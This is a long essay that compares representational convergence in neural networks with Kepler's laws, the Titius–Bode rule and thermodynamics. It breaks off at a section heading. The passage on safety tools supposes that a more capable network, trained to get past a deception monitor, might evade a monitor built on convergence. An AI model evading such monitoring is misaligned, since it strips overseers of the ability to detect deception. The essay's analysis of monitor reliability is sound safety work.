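# Empirical Laws That Came Before Their Theories, and What They Suggest About Convergence Between Neural Networks

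## Why compare convergence between neural networks with Kepler's laws or thermodynamics?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic. It runs the network on many examples and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers to reduce the errors. Chatbots, image generators and programs that predict protein structures all work this way.

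For each input, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, one per artificial neuron. That list is the network's representation of the input. In a language model, which learns from text, the list for "dog" is close to the lists for "pet" and "furry" and far from the list for "molasses" (example from Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026).

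Two separately trained networks can represent the same input with different lists of numbers, so comparing the lists directly is pointless. Researchers instead feed the same words or pictures to both networks and score how consistently the items that sit near each other in one also sit near each other in the other. Since the mid-2010s, they have found that different networks often represent the same inputs in similar, though far from identical, ways. A few studies also found that the resemblance grew as networks became more capable. The term "representational convergence" covers both findings.

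In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported convergence even between language models and vision models, and argued that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who has advised three of the four, thinks they are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that their test used pictures and captions chosen to carry much the same information, while most data has features that are hard to translate from one form to another. Similar findings have come from other fields. *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, from Imperial College London, describes seven independently developed models of atomic interactions that organise atomic environments in much the same way. No accepted theory explains why this convergence happens,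 when it should happen or how far it goes.

### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. People state their intentions using concepts such as honesty or harm, but a network contains only lists of numbers. If networks form roughly the same concepts as people, something in those numbers corresponds to "honest", and engineers might be able to find it, monitor it or use it to train the system. One explicit version of this hope is the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which the world has low-dimensional summaries that many kinds of mind will learn to use.

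Convergence might also save a lot of labour, since a tool that reads one network's concepts could then work on the next network with little change. An early sign of this is a method, devised in 2025, for translating one language model's internal representations of sentences into another's.

This reasoning has a gap, because similarity scores between networks only measure how closely the networks agree with each other. Two networks could agree closely on concepts that no person shares, and an engineer looking for "honest" inside either one would find a different concept.

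### Some definitions

An *empirical regularity* is a pattern that people have established by measurement, without deriving it from anything deeper. For example, Kepler used astronomical records to find his third law, which states that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. A *theory* derives a regularity from stated assumptions, which show when it should hold or fail, as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation do for Kepler's laws. Accuracy alone does not make a theory. In discussing equations discovered by computers, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a flexible enough algorithm can reproduce a dataset while giving no insight into what produced it. Its tests of an equation's depth include how many separate laws the equation unifies and whether it supports reasoning about what would have happened under different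 conditions.

The *domain of validity* of a regularity or theory is the range of conditions under which it holds to a stated accuracy. For example, Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to the pull on it, holds until the pull is strong enough to deform the spring permanently.

An *out-of-distribution* input comes from conditions unlike those in which a system learned or a pattern was measured, such as a night-time photograph given to a network trained only on daylight photographs. A system or pattern has *adversarial reliability* if it continues to hold when someone, or an optimisation process, searches for cases that break it. For example, a spam filter has it if the filter still catches spammers' messages after they repeatedly reword them. A filter could cope well with unfamiliar mail and still lack adversarial reliability, because spammers look for wording that the filter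 misses.

### The alchemy dispute

The comparison with older sciences became a public dispute in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting an award for an older paper with Ben Recht. He credited the alchemists with discovering metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), though they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes Rahimi as writing that "alchemy is fine" for photo-sharing services, but that he wanted something more rigorous beneath systems that govern health care and civil debate.

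Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day that the charge was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering artefacts have almost always come before the theory: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics. His explanation was that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He also thought that insisting on theory had held the field back. Researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would settle on a solution. He wrote that blaming engineers for the lack of theory was like "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz", the later physicists who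 helped to found thermodynamics.

LeCun's account of the order of events has good support. The physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf agrees with him in Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) and adds the example of ships, which people built for millennia before anyone wrote down the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion in the 19th century. But Dijkgraaf also notes that mechanical engines and higher speeds then created a need for theory. Shipbuilders' experience came from slower vessels and was a less certain guide to faster ones.

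Rahimi answered within hours in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He conceded that mathematics for its own sake would not help, and that alchemical approaches were important because they fix immediate problems. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let researchers explain their insights to one another. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which he and Recht posted after the conference, prioritizes better experiments over more theory.

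In one of their examples, practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent, the standard training method, can fit it, and a faster method may then do worse on new data. So gradient descent succeeds partly because people keep the designs that suit it. Convergence could have a similar source. If the networks that researchers compare come from a narrow range of designs and training methods, they may resemble each other partly for that reason, and a network built differently might not resemble them.

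LeCun's follow-up was more pessimistic about theory than his first reply. He told Rahimi that simple theorems specific to neural networks might not exist, for the same reasons that the three-body problem (predicting the motion of three masses that pull on one another) has no simple general solution. But Newton's theory still covers three bodies, and astronomers compute the answer numerically. A theory of neural networks could likewise be useful even if it yields no simple theorems.

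The machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert later criticized the analogy itself. He told VentureBeat that engineering such as telescopes and steam engines was based on natural science that people already understood. Engineers can dam a stream or a river because theory captures the basic dynamics at any size, he argued, whereas large language models are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate". He seems wrong about the steam engine, since the relevant science came afterwards. His point about size is harder to dismiss. An engineer with a theory of dams can work out what changes when a dam gets bigger, instead of having to guess from a record of successful small dams.

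### The argument that a theory will come

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed version of LeCun's optimism. Written by fourteen researchers, many with a background in physics-style theory, it argues that a "learning mechanics" is already taking shape. It also argues that the main difficulty of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, is complexity, since very little is hidden. A researcher can record every weight (the adjustable numbers), activation and training step, which is more than Kepler could do with planets.

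Simon and colleagues' evidence includes simplified networks that people can solve exactly, limits such as infinitely wide layers, where the mathematics is easier, and methods for working out how training settings should change with a network's size. It also includes simple empirical laws. Kepler, Boyle and Hooke found regularities that others explained later, and Simon and colleagues expect the same to happen in deep learning. Their best-known example of such a regularity is the neural scaling law, a formula linking a network's error to its size, data and computation. Nobody can yet predict its exponents from first principles across realistic settings.

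A less famous example is closer to being explained, and it better shows what an explanation adds. Gradient descent trains a network by stepping downhill on a landscape whose height is the network's error. The size of each step depends on a setting called the learning rate, η. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that the sharpest curvature at the network's position on this landscape typically climbs during training and then hovers near 2/η. A simple bowl with curvature λ shows part of the reason. Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηλ). If λ is below 2/η, that factor lies between −1 and 1, and the steps approach the bottom. If λ is above 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last.

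The bowl explains why 2/η is special, but it also predicts that training should diverge there, and real training usually doesn't. Later work showed that this is because, in a real landscape, the growing oscillations push the network back towards regions of lower curvature. Researchers can now closely predict the path of training when every step uses the whole dataset. The extension to the noisier methods used in everyday practice is incomplete, and the initial rise in curvature still has no quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

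The paper by Simon and colleagues discusses convergence under the heading "universal phenomena". They list cases where networks with different random starting points, widths, architectures, training datasets, training objectives or kinds of data form similar representations, sometimes down to individual neurons. They also mention resemblances to biological brains, but call their extent controversial. They expect behaviour shared by many systems to depend on what those systems have in common, and so to have a simpler explanation than any one network would.

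The paper's table of analogies pairs scaling laws with Kepler's laws, and universal representations with critical phenomena, in which very different materials behave alike near certain transitions. That seems right, because Kepler's third law predicts the length of a planet's year from its distance from the sun, which astronomers can check, while convergence has no comparable formula so far. The paper lists the sense in which differently trained models learn similar representations as an open problem, and it warns that the apparent trend depends heavily on which similarity score a researcher chooses.

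Jeff Clune, an AI researcher at the University of British Columbia, expressed one common doubt about the forecast when he told Quanta Magazine that "You can't reduce a trillion-parameter system to simple explanations". Another is that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reasonably reply to the second doubt that the systems worth explaining are recent, that convergence only became visible in the last few years of scaling, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop.

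The historical list is weaker evidence than it looks, because it contains only regularities that did get a theory. Eighteenth-century astronomers also had the Titius–Bode law, an arithmetic rule for the spacing of the planets. It fitted the planets they knew, and when Uranus was discovered in 1781, its distance from the Sun was within a few per cent of the prediction. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the rule predicted nearly 39. No accepted theory ever derived the rule. An observer in 1800 would have had trouble explaining why it deserved less confidence than Kepler's laws.

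### Waiting for a theory and relying on the pattern

People use these precedents to argue both that a theory of convergence will come and that the regularity is safe to use in the meantime. In the 2017 argument between Rahimi and LeCun, people tended to blur these two claims. Yiran Chen of Duke University tried to reconcile the two sides, telling readers of Synced that Rahimi meant deep learning lacked a clear explanation and LeCun meant it could solve problems without one. Even if both are right, it is still unclear whether to put such a system in charge of anything important.

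Expecting a theory to explain convergence eventually does little to justify relying on convergence now. A theory that arrives in twenty years will not help a monitoring tool that fails next year. Kepler's laws predicted the planets well enough before Newton explained them, and would have done so even if he never had. They were safe to use because astronomers applied them to the same planets, on orbits that earlier observers had followed for a long time.

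A safety tool built on convergence would face harder conditions. If engineers find the pattern that marks deception in today's networks and look for it in a more capable successor, they are relying on convergence to hold for a network nobody has measured and inputs nobody has tried. If training also rewards the successor for getting past the monitor, they need adversarial reliability too. Kepler's laws are a poor precedent for this because planets don't adapt to evade them. Cryptography is a closer one, since every cipher has opponents. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares cryptography to alchemy in the period before the work of Claude Shannon, and that of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, gave the field modern foundations.

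Even the theory that Simon and colleagues predict might not be enough for this use. They want it to provide rigorous foundations for AI safety work and to be explicit about where it stops applying. But they favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case bounds, which cover every case in a specified set, and they expect the theory to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". An input designed to evade a monitor may well be one of those cases.

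## What did Newton's theory add to Kepler's laws?

Johannes Kepler completed his three laws of planetary motion in 1618, nearly seventy years before Isaac Newton published a theory that explained them. They are:

- The ellipse law: each planet moves in an ellipse, a flattened circle, with the Sun at one focus, a point to one side of the centre.
- The area law: the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so a planet speeds up as it gets closer to the Sun.
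- The third law: T² is proportional to a³, where T is a planet's year and a is its average distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last √(5.2³), or about 11.86 Earth years, and it does.

### How Kepler found them

Kepler worked from the records of Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman who had measured the planets' positions with the naked eye more accurately than anyone before him. He worked mostly on Mars, which returns to the same point in its orbit every 687 days. Earth is then at a different point in its own orbit, so two sightings 687 days apart gave Kepler two lines that crossed at Mars, and he could triangulate its distance. According to Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Lecture Notes*, even the best Copernican model's position for Mars was off by 8 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). This was only about a quarter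 of the Moon's width, but Kepler trusted Tycho's measurements enough to give up on circular orbits.

Kepler had much less evidence that the other planets' orbits were ellipses than he had for Mars. *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) reports that he barely checked them before extending the ellipse to all the planets, because he was convinced that nature's harmony required it. More checking would not have helped much, because Tycho's data could not distinguish the other planets' ellipses from off-centre circles, as Tufts University's *Kepler’s Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014) explains. Even the orbit of Mars is only 0.4 per cent narrower than it is long.

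Kepler found the third law by comparing the planets with one another. He had been looking for a link between speed and distance since 1596, and his first idea did not fit. The Tufts University notes describe the law he settled on as close to curve fitting to a handful of planets. The fit was good, though, and his distances differ from modern values by 0.01 per cent for Mars to 0.38 per cent for Saturn.

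### How well the laws served without a theory

In 1627 Kepler published the *Rudolphine Tables*, which astronomers could use to calculate each planet's position on a given date. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008), earlier models were typically off by several degrees, and Kepler's system was nearly 100 times more accurate. Kepler used the tables to predict that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631. He died in 1630, but *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) describes how the French astronomer Pierre Gassendi used Kepler's notice to prepare and saw the crossing despite cloudy weather.

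This success persuaded astronomers to adopt the ellipse, but not the rest of Kepler's system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* rejects the common story that Newton explained laws that everyone already accepted. By 1680 Newton knew of seven ways to calculate orbits, and George Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, puts them all at roughly the same accuracy, within about 5 arcminutes. All seven used ellipses, but only two used the area law, which required laborious calculation. Most of the others replaced it with a geometric construction. Only two used the third law to calculate distances. Astronomers therefore could not tell from forecasting accuracy that Kepler's version was the one to build on.

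The laws also had known failures. *Stirring Astronomy into Theology* (2008) notes that from the 1660s astronomers considered Kepler's tables the best for the planets but not for the Moon, for which several theories competed. *A Kepler's note on secular inequalities* (2014) says that Kepler himself compared his tables with observations Regiomontanus and Bernard Walther had made more than a century earlier. He concluded that Jupiter, Saturn and Mars had slow irregularities that would take centuries of observation to work out.

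So Kepler's laws worked well for the narrow job of forecasting the known planets' positions over the next few decades to within several arcminutes. Their users could see some of the errors but couldn't calculate how large they would be elsewhere.

### Newton's derivation and the size of the error

Newton proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force GMm/r², where M and m are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Suppose that a planet of mass m moves in a circle of radius r around a Sun of mass M, and that the Sun stays still. To keep to the circle, the planet must accelerate towards the centre at 4π²r/T². Setting the force equal to mass times acceleration gives

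GMm/r² = 4π²mr/T²

The planet's mass cancels, which leaves

r³/T² = GM/4π²

The right-hand side is the same for every planet, and this is Kepler's third law.

But the Sun does not stay still, because the planet pulls on it too. Both bodies circle their common centre of mass. If the distance between them is a, the planet's own circle has the smaller radius aM/(M + m). The force depends on the full distance a, while the acceleration depends on the smaller radius:

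GMm/a² = (4π²m/T²) × aM/(M + m)

which rearranges to

a³/T² = G(M + m)/4π²

Newton's formula includes the planet's mass, so Kepler's third law is slightly wrong, by a different amount for each planet. Jupiter's mass is about 1/1047 of the Sun's, so its value of a³/T² should be 1/1047, or 0.096 per cent, higher than that of a planet with negligible mass. The length of the year depends on the square root of this quantity, so at Jupiter's distance Kepler's law gives a year 0.048 per cent too long, about two days in 4,333. Modern measurements show the difference. Jupiter's average distance is 5.203 times the Earth's, and its year lasts 11.862 Earth years. The cube of the distance is 140.85 and the square of the year is 140.71, a gap of 0.10 per cent (rounding the distance could shift this by about 0.03 percentage points).

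Kepler could not have found this correction in his data, because it amounts to 0.03 per cent of Jupiter's distance and his figure for that distance was off by 0.05 per cent. He also could not have learned from the data how badly the law could fail elsewhere, since every planet is far lighter than the Sun. Newton's formula also applies when the two masses are similar. It predicts, for example, that two stars of equal mass circle each other in 71 per cent of the time that a small planet would take to orbit one of them at the same distance.

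Newton's theory also implies that Kepler's ellipse law is only approximate, since a planet would follow an exact ellipse only if it were alone with the Sun. Newton wrote in a manuscript of about 1685 that the planets "neither move exactly in ellipses nor revolve twice in the same orbit" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Newton derived an exact law of gravity from planetary motions he knew to be inexact by relying on relationships in which a small error in the evidence leads to only a small error in the conclusion. The elliptical shape of an orbit doesn't meet this condition. A force that grows in proportion to distance also produces an ellipse, but with the centre of force at the middle instead of at a focus. In a nearly circular orbit those two points almost coincide, so a tiny error in locating the Sun could lead to a completely different law.

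Newton instead used the slow rotation of an orbit's long axis. If the force varies as the distance to the power n, a nearly circular orbit obeys

n = (180/θ)² − 3

where θ is the angle in degrees between the planet's farthest and nearest points. An orbit that does not rotate has θ = 180, which gives n = −2, the inverse-square law. The Moon's orbit rotates by about 3 degrees per revolution, so θ is 181.5 and n is about −2.016. Newton blamed the small excess on the Sun's pull. He was right, but his own calculations accounted for only about half of it, and Alexis Clairaut closed the gap two decades after Newton's death.

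### Predictions beyond Kepler's data

The drift that Kepler had noticed in Jupiter and Saturn was one of the theory's hardest tests. Edmond Halley, the English astronomer, estimated that over 2,000 years Jupiter had moved 3°49′ ahead of where it would have been at a steady rate, while Saturn had fallen 9°16′ behind. Newton attributed the irregularities to the planets' pull on each other, but thought the main irregularity would repeat about every 19 years, each time Jupiter overtook Saturn. By the 1720s, observations had shown that the true period was much longer.

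Pierre-Simon Laplace solved the problem in the 1780s, about a century after Newton's book. *The Great Inequality of Jupiter and Saturn, Part 3* (Plaice) traces the mathematics that made his solution possible. Five of Jupiter's years last almost as long as two of Saturn's (59.3 and 58.9 Earth years), so the planets keep meeting in nearly the same places, and the effects of their small pulls on each other accumulate. Because the match is imperfect, the meeting places shift, and the effect reverses and repeats over about 880 years. One planet gains the orbital energy that the other loses, so Jupiter's gain is about 3/7 of Saturn's lag. Saturn's lag of 9°16′ therefore implies a gain of 3°58′ for Jupiter, compared with Halley's 3°49′. If Halley's trend had continued forever, Jupiter would have kept drifting slowly towards the Sun and Saturn away from it, but the theory showed that both drifts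 would reverse.

Comets were further still from Kepler's data, and he had thought that they travelled in straight lines. Under Newton's theory, they could follow long, thin ellipses, and Halley proposed that the comets of 1607 and 1682 were a single comet that returned about every 75 years. Someone with no theory could have predicted the next return by repeating the interval, which would have put the comet's closest approach to the Sun in August 1757. Clairaut and two colleagues calculated that Jupiter and Saturn would delay it by 618 days, until mid-April 1759, give or take a month. The closest approach came on 13 March 1759, about a month before their date and 19 months after the date given by repeating the interval.

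Neptune is the most famous case. Uranus kept straying from its calculated path, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course. Johann Galle in Berlin received Le Verrier's letter in September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within 1 degree of the predicted position. Le Verrier's predicted orbit was less accurate, with an average distance from the Sun of about 36 astronomical units (the Earth's is one) instead of the true 30.07. The predicted direction was accurate because the pull on Uranus had been strongest when the two planets were close together, which showed fairly clearly where Neptune was.

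In each case astronomers treated a gap between calculation and observation as a sign of something they had left out. Smith considers the success of this approach much stronger evidence for Newton's theory than simple agreement, because each missing cause also had to produce other effects that astronomers could check. By the end of the 19th century, Newtonian predictions were accurate to about 2 or 3 arcseconds (sixtieths of an arcminute), roughly 100 times better than Kepler's rules.

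Neural networks can show the same difference between forecasting and explaining. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, on simulated orbits. The transformer forecast long stretches of an orbit accurately, but when adapted to new tasks, it mostly did not extrapolate as Newtonian mechanics would require. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributed this partly to how many past positions the network received as input. With a long record of positions, transformers learned a Keplerian model based on the shape of the whole orbit. With a short record, and with some general assumptions about space and time built in, they learned a Newtonian model based on local forces. So networks that learn to predict the same orbits may represent them differently.

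### Mercury and the planet Vulcan

The theory's success with Neptune made its failure with Mercury hard to recognise. Mercury's orbit rotates, so that its closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, moves forward. The gravity of the other planets causes most of this rotation. Big Think's *We know that Einstein’s general relativity is superior to Newton’s gravity* lists their contributions in arcseconds per century: 277.9 from Venus, 153.6 from Jupiter, 90.0 from the Earth and about 10 from all the rest. These add up to about 531, but the observed figure is about 574.

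Le Verrier found the discrepancy in 1859. *Solar-system tests of the relativistic gravity* (Ni, 2016) describes it as the first observed effect of relativistic gravity. Le Verrier tried the method that had worked for Uranus and proposed unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. After an amateur astronomer reported a dark spot crossing the Sun, Le Verrier calculated an orbit of just under 20 days for the supposed planet, which he named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, including during total eclipses, but it was not there.

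Asaph Hall, an American astronomer, tried changing the law instead. In 1894 he suggested that gravity falls off with distance to the power 2.00000016. The unexplained 43 arcseconds are spread over 415 orbits, so θ exceeds 180 degrees by about 0.05 arcseconds, and Newton's formula for n then gives Hall's exponent. Hall had chosen the exponent to fit Mercury's motion, but it also changed the predicted motion of the Moon, and better calculations of the Moon's orbit soon ruled it out.

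Albert Einstein's general relativity explained the excess in 1915. As ThatsMaths' *Mercury’s Mercurial Orbit* (2022) explains, it adds a tiny term to Newton's force that falls off as the fourth power of distance. The extra rotation per orbit, in radians, is

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

where c is the speed of light and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds a century, with nothing adjusted to fit. For the Earth it gives about 4. Einstein's theory thus did for Newton's what Newton's had done for Kepler's laws, by showing where the older account was safe and how large its errors were.

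At 43 arcseconds a century, the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit takes more than 8,000 years to reach one degree. Astronomers noticed it only because they could use Newton's theory to calculate how every other planet should affect the orbit. But they could not tell from the theory whether a discrepancy meant a missing planet or a faulty law. Le Verrier attributed discrepancies in the orbits of both Uranus and Mercury to unseen planets, and he was right only about Uranus.

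### The Titius–Bode rule as a comparison

All this might suggest that a good empirical law is a theory waiting to happen. The Titius–Bode rule, which never got a theory, is a useful check on that idea. Johann Titius published it in 1766 and Johann Bode popularised it from 1772. In astronomical units, the rule is

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on outwards. Mercury is an exception, for which the second term is simply zero.

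| Body | n | Rule | Actual distance | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | none | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
| Ceres | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.58 | +4% |
| Uranus | 6 | 19.6 | 19.22 | +2% |
| Neptune | 7 | 38.8 | 30.07 | +29% |

Nobody knew of Uranus, Ceres or Neptune when Titius published the rule. After Uranus was found close to the next value in the series, Bode urged astronomers to look for a planet in the gap between Mars and Jupiter, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres there. The rule's values roughly double at each step, so a planet placed at random would have about a 6 per cent chance of landing as close to one of them as Uranus did, and about a 4 per cent chance of landing as close as Ceres did. The chance of both is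 roughly 1 in 500. Many researchers today would publish on weaker evidence. Le Verrier used the rule's distance as a starting point in his search for Neptune, but Neptune did not fit the rule.

Even without Newton's theory, there were some reasons to trust Kepler's third law more than the Titius–Bode rule. The fair comparison is with the third law in 1630, because by 1800 it had that theory behind it. The Tufts University notes make this comparison, and warn that with so few planets the third law could have been a numerical accident like the Titius–Bode rule. But the third law was more accurate, with errors in distance below 0.4 per cent, while the Titius–Bode rule missed Mars and Saturn by 4 or 5 per cent. The third law was also less flexible. The Titius–Bode rule needs two constants, a doubling and a special exception for Mercury to describe six planets.

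I would put most weight on whether the pattern carries over to a new system.

The moons of Jupiter provide that test. If the distance of Io, the innermost of the four large moons, is set to 1, the third law uses the moons' periods to put Europa, Ganymede and Callisto at 1.591, 2.539 and 4.465. The measured distances are 1.592, 2.539 and 4.467. A rule of the Titius–Bode form can fit Io and Europa exactly, but it puts Ganymede at 2.78 and Callisto at 5.14. If Io is treated as the exception to the doubling, as Mercury is among the planets, the rule gives 2.18 and 3.37, which are no better.

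An astronomer in 1800 could have run this test and become suspicious of the rule. But its supporters could have adjusted it, as Johann Wurm had in 1787 when he proposed a version that took in the moons of Jupiter and Saturn. The test would have shown little in 1630, because the measurements of Jupiter's moons that Kepler used matched his law only to within about 30 per cent. The nearest equivalent for convergence is to measure it in networks built and trained quite differently from those in which researchers first found it, without adjusting the similarity score to get the desired answer.

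### Which regularities people remember

Kepler found other patterns in the same planets. In 1596 he proposed that there were exactly six planets because the five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, fitted between their spheres, and the distances roughly matched. Later he argued that the planets' fastest and slowest speeds formed musical ratios, and the third law was a by-product of the book that made this argument. The Tufts University notes suggest that this book was probably his favourite of his own works, and that it is doubtful whether he considered the third law as important as later astronomers did. A reader in 1620 guessing which of Kepler's patterns would lead to a great theory could easily have picked the solids or the musical ratios.

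Newton's record is mixed too. In the second book of his *Principia*, he tried to do for the resistance of air and water what he had done for gravity, by adding separate terms that depend on different powers of speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as merely a curve fit. Researchers understood only in the early 20th century that no formula of that kind could work, because the effects of a fluid's viscosity and inertia do not simply add together.

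People rarely mention the solids, the musical ratios or the resistance formula when they list empirical laws that came before their theories, because they select examples by their later success. Later success even affected the name of Kepler's rules, which astronomers began to call "laws" only after Newton had published. Kepler's case shows that a regularity can be useful for decades before a theory explains it, but not how likely any particular regularity is to get a theory. To estimate those odds, a historian would need a list of patterns that people took seriously at the time, compiled without regard to what happened next. The list would have to include the Titius–Bode rule and the geometric constructions that forecast the planets about as well as Kepler's area law did.

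## What did statistical mechanics add to thermodynamics?

Thermodynamics is the science of heat, work and temperature. Statistical mechanics explains these by the motion of molecules, and it uses probabilities because there are too many molecules to follow individually. Physicists had most of thermodynamics by 1865, when many of them still doubted that molecules existed, and statistical mechanics took its modern form around 1900. LeCun relied on this order when he told Rahimi that the steam engine came before its science. But thermodynamics is a more complicated precedent than Kepler's laws, because it already contained some theory, as well as measured patterns, before the molecular account.

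### The gas laws

In 1662 Robert Boyle reported that the pressure of a fixed amount of air is inversely proportional to its volume, so squeezing the air into half the space doubles the pressure. In 1802 Joseph Gay-Lussac found that air, hydrogen, carbon dioxide and several other gases all expand by the same fraction, about 0.375 of their volume, between the freezing and boiling points of water. Today physicists combine the two laws as

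PV = NkT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules and k a tiny constant named after Ludwig Boltzmann. T is the temperature in kelvins, which start at −273 °C. Early experimenters used a version without N or k, since they had no way of counting molecules.

According to *Equipartition of energy, Avogadro law and ratio of specific heats*, nobody observed significant deviations from these laws until Victor Regnault began a long series of careful experiments around 1840. Regnault also noticed that the deviations became negligible at low density. He had therefore found roughly where the laws hold by measurement, without a theory. But he could not calculate the deviation for a gas that nobody had measured.

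### Carnot's limit on every engine

Steam engines improved for more than a century with little help from theory. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, complained that attempts to improve them were still "directed almost by chance". He asked whether there was a limit to the work an engine could get from a given amount of heat, and he wanted an answer for "all imaginable heat-engines", whatever their mechanism or working fluid.

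A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. Carnot imagined an engine that wastes as little as possible. It is a cylinder of gas with a piston, and it repeats four steps:

1. The gas expands while touching the hot body, which keeps it at temperature Th. It takes in heat Qh.
2. The gas continues to expand with no heat entering or leaving, and cools to Tc.
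3. The piston compresses the gas while it touches the cold body, at Tc. The gas gives up heat Qc.
4. The piston compresses the gas further, with no heat entering or leaving, until it is back at its original temperature and volume.

The hot gas pushes the piston out harder than the cold gas pushes back during compression, so the engine does more work than it uses to compress the gas. Because heat in this engine never flows between bodies at different temperatures, the engine can also run backwards, using work to move heat from the cold body to the hot one, as a refrigerator does.

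In steps 1 and 3 the volume of the gas changes by the same ratio, r, and the heat that it exchanges is proportional to T ln r. So Qc/Qh equals Tc/Th. The work is Qh − Qc, and the engine's efficiency is

(Qh − Qc)/Qh = 1 − Tc/Th

Suppose the boiler is at 450 K (177 °C) and the condenser at 300 K (27 °C). The efficiency is then 1 − 300/450, or one third. For every 900 joules of heat, the engine does 300 joules of work and passes 600 joules to the condenser.

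Suppose an inventor has a better engine, which gets 400 joules of work from the same 900 joules and passes on only 500. The inventor could use 300 joules of that work to run Carnot's engine backwards, taking 600 joules from the condenser and returning 900 to the boiler. The boiler would end up as it started. The condenser would have lost 100 joules, and the two machines would have turned all of it into work. A ship with this equipment could cross the ocean without fuel by cooling the seawater. The ship would conserve energy, but physicists still call such a machine perpetual motion of the second kind, and nobody has ever built one.

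Carnot's own version of the argument assumed that heat was a fluid, "caloric", which drives an engine by falling from hot to cold, as water drives a mill. On that view, the inventor's two machines would create work from nothing. James Joule's experiments in the 1840s showed that work and heat can turn into each other, so the caloric theory was wrong. Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) in 1851 kept Carnot's conclusion but based it on a new premise, the second law of thermodynamics. In Clausius's version, heat never passes from a colder body to a hotter one unless something else changes too. Erlichson (1999), in *Sadi Carnot, 'Founder of the Second Law of Thermodynamics'*, still credits Carnot with the law, even though he used the caloric theory. Carnot himself had doubts about that theory, and wrote that its main principles needed "the most careful examination".

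Carnot also did not have the formula 1 − Tc/Th. He could show that the limit depended only on the two temperatures, but he did not know whether heat falling from 100 °C to 50 °C would do more or less work than heat falling from 50 °C to 0 °C. The formula gives a limit of 13.4 per cent for the first and 15.5 per cent for the second.

Clausius used Carnot's result to define a new quantity, entropy, as *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) explains. A body that takes in heat Q at temperature T gains entropy Q/T. In the example above, Carnot's engine takes 900/450 = 2 joules per kelvin of entropy from the boiler and gives 600/300 = 2 to the condenser, so the total does not change. The inventor's engine would also take 2 from the boiler but would give the condenser only 500/300 = 1.67, so the total would fall. The second law can therefore be restated as the rule that the total entropy of an isolated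 system never falls.

Unlike Kepler's laws, this bound covers machines that nobody has designed yet. The argument uses only the heat that goes in, the work that comes out and the fact that the engine returns to its starting state, so a patent examiner can reject the inventor's engine without looking inside it. The bound has held for two centuries despite inventors' strong incentives to beat it. For the first few decades of that time, physicists had no correct account of what heat was.

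The early evidence for the second law also came from attempts to do what it forbids. Carnot supported his premise by pointing out that every attempt at perpetual motion had failed. His example was the electric battery, then about 25 years old, which some people had thought could run forever. They built "dry" versions that were supposed never to change, but they all ran down with use.

An engine could reach the bound only if heat moved between bodies at the same temperature, but heat doesn't flow without a temperature difference. Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, calls this idea of a reversible process internally contradictory. Carnot answered that the difference could be arbitrarily small, so a real engine can approach the bound without reaching it. The bound also covers only efficiency, not safety, and boiler explosions continued long after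 1824.

### Principle theories and constructive theories

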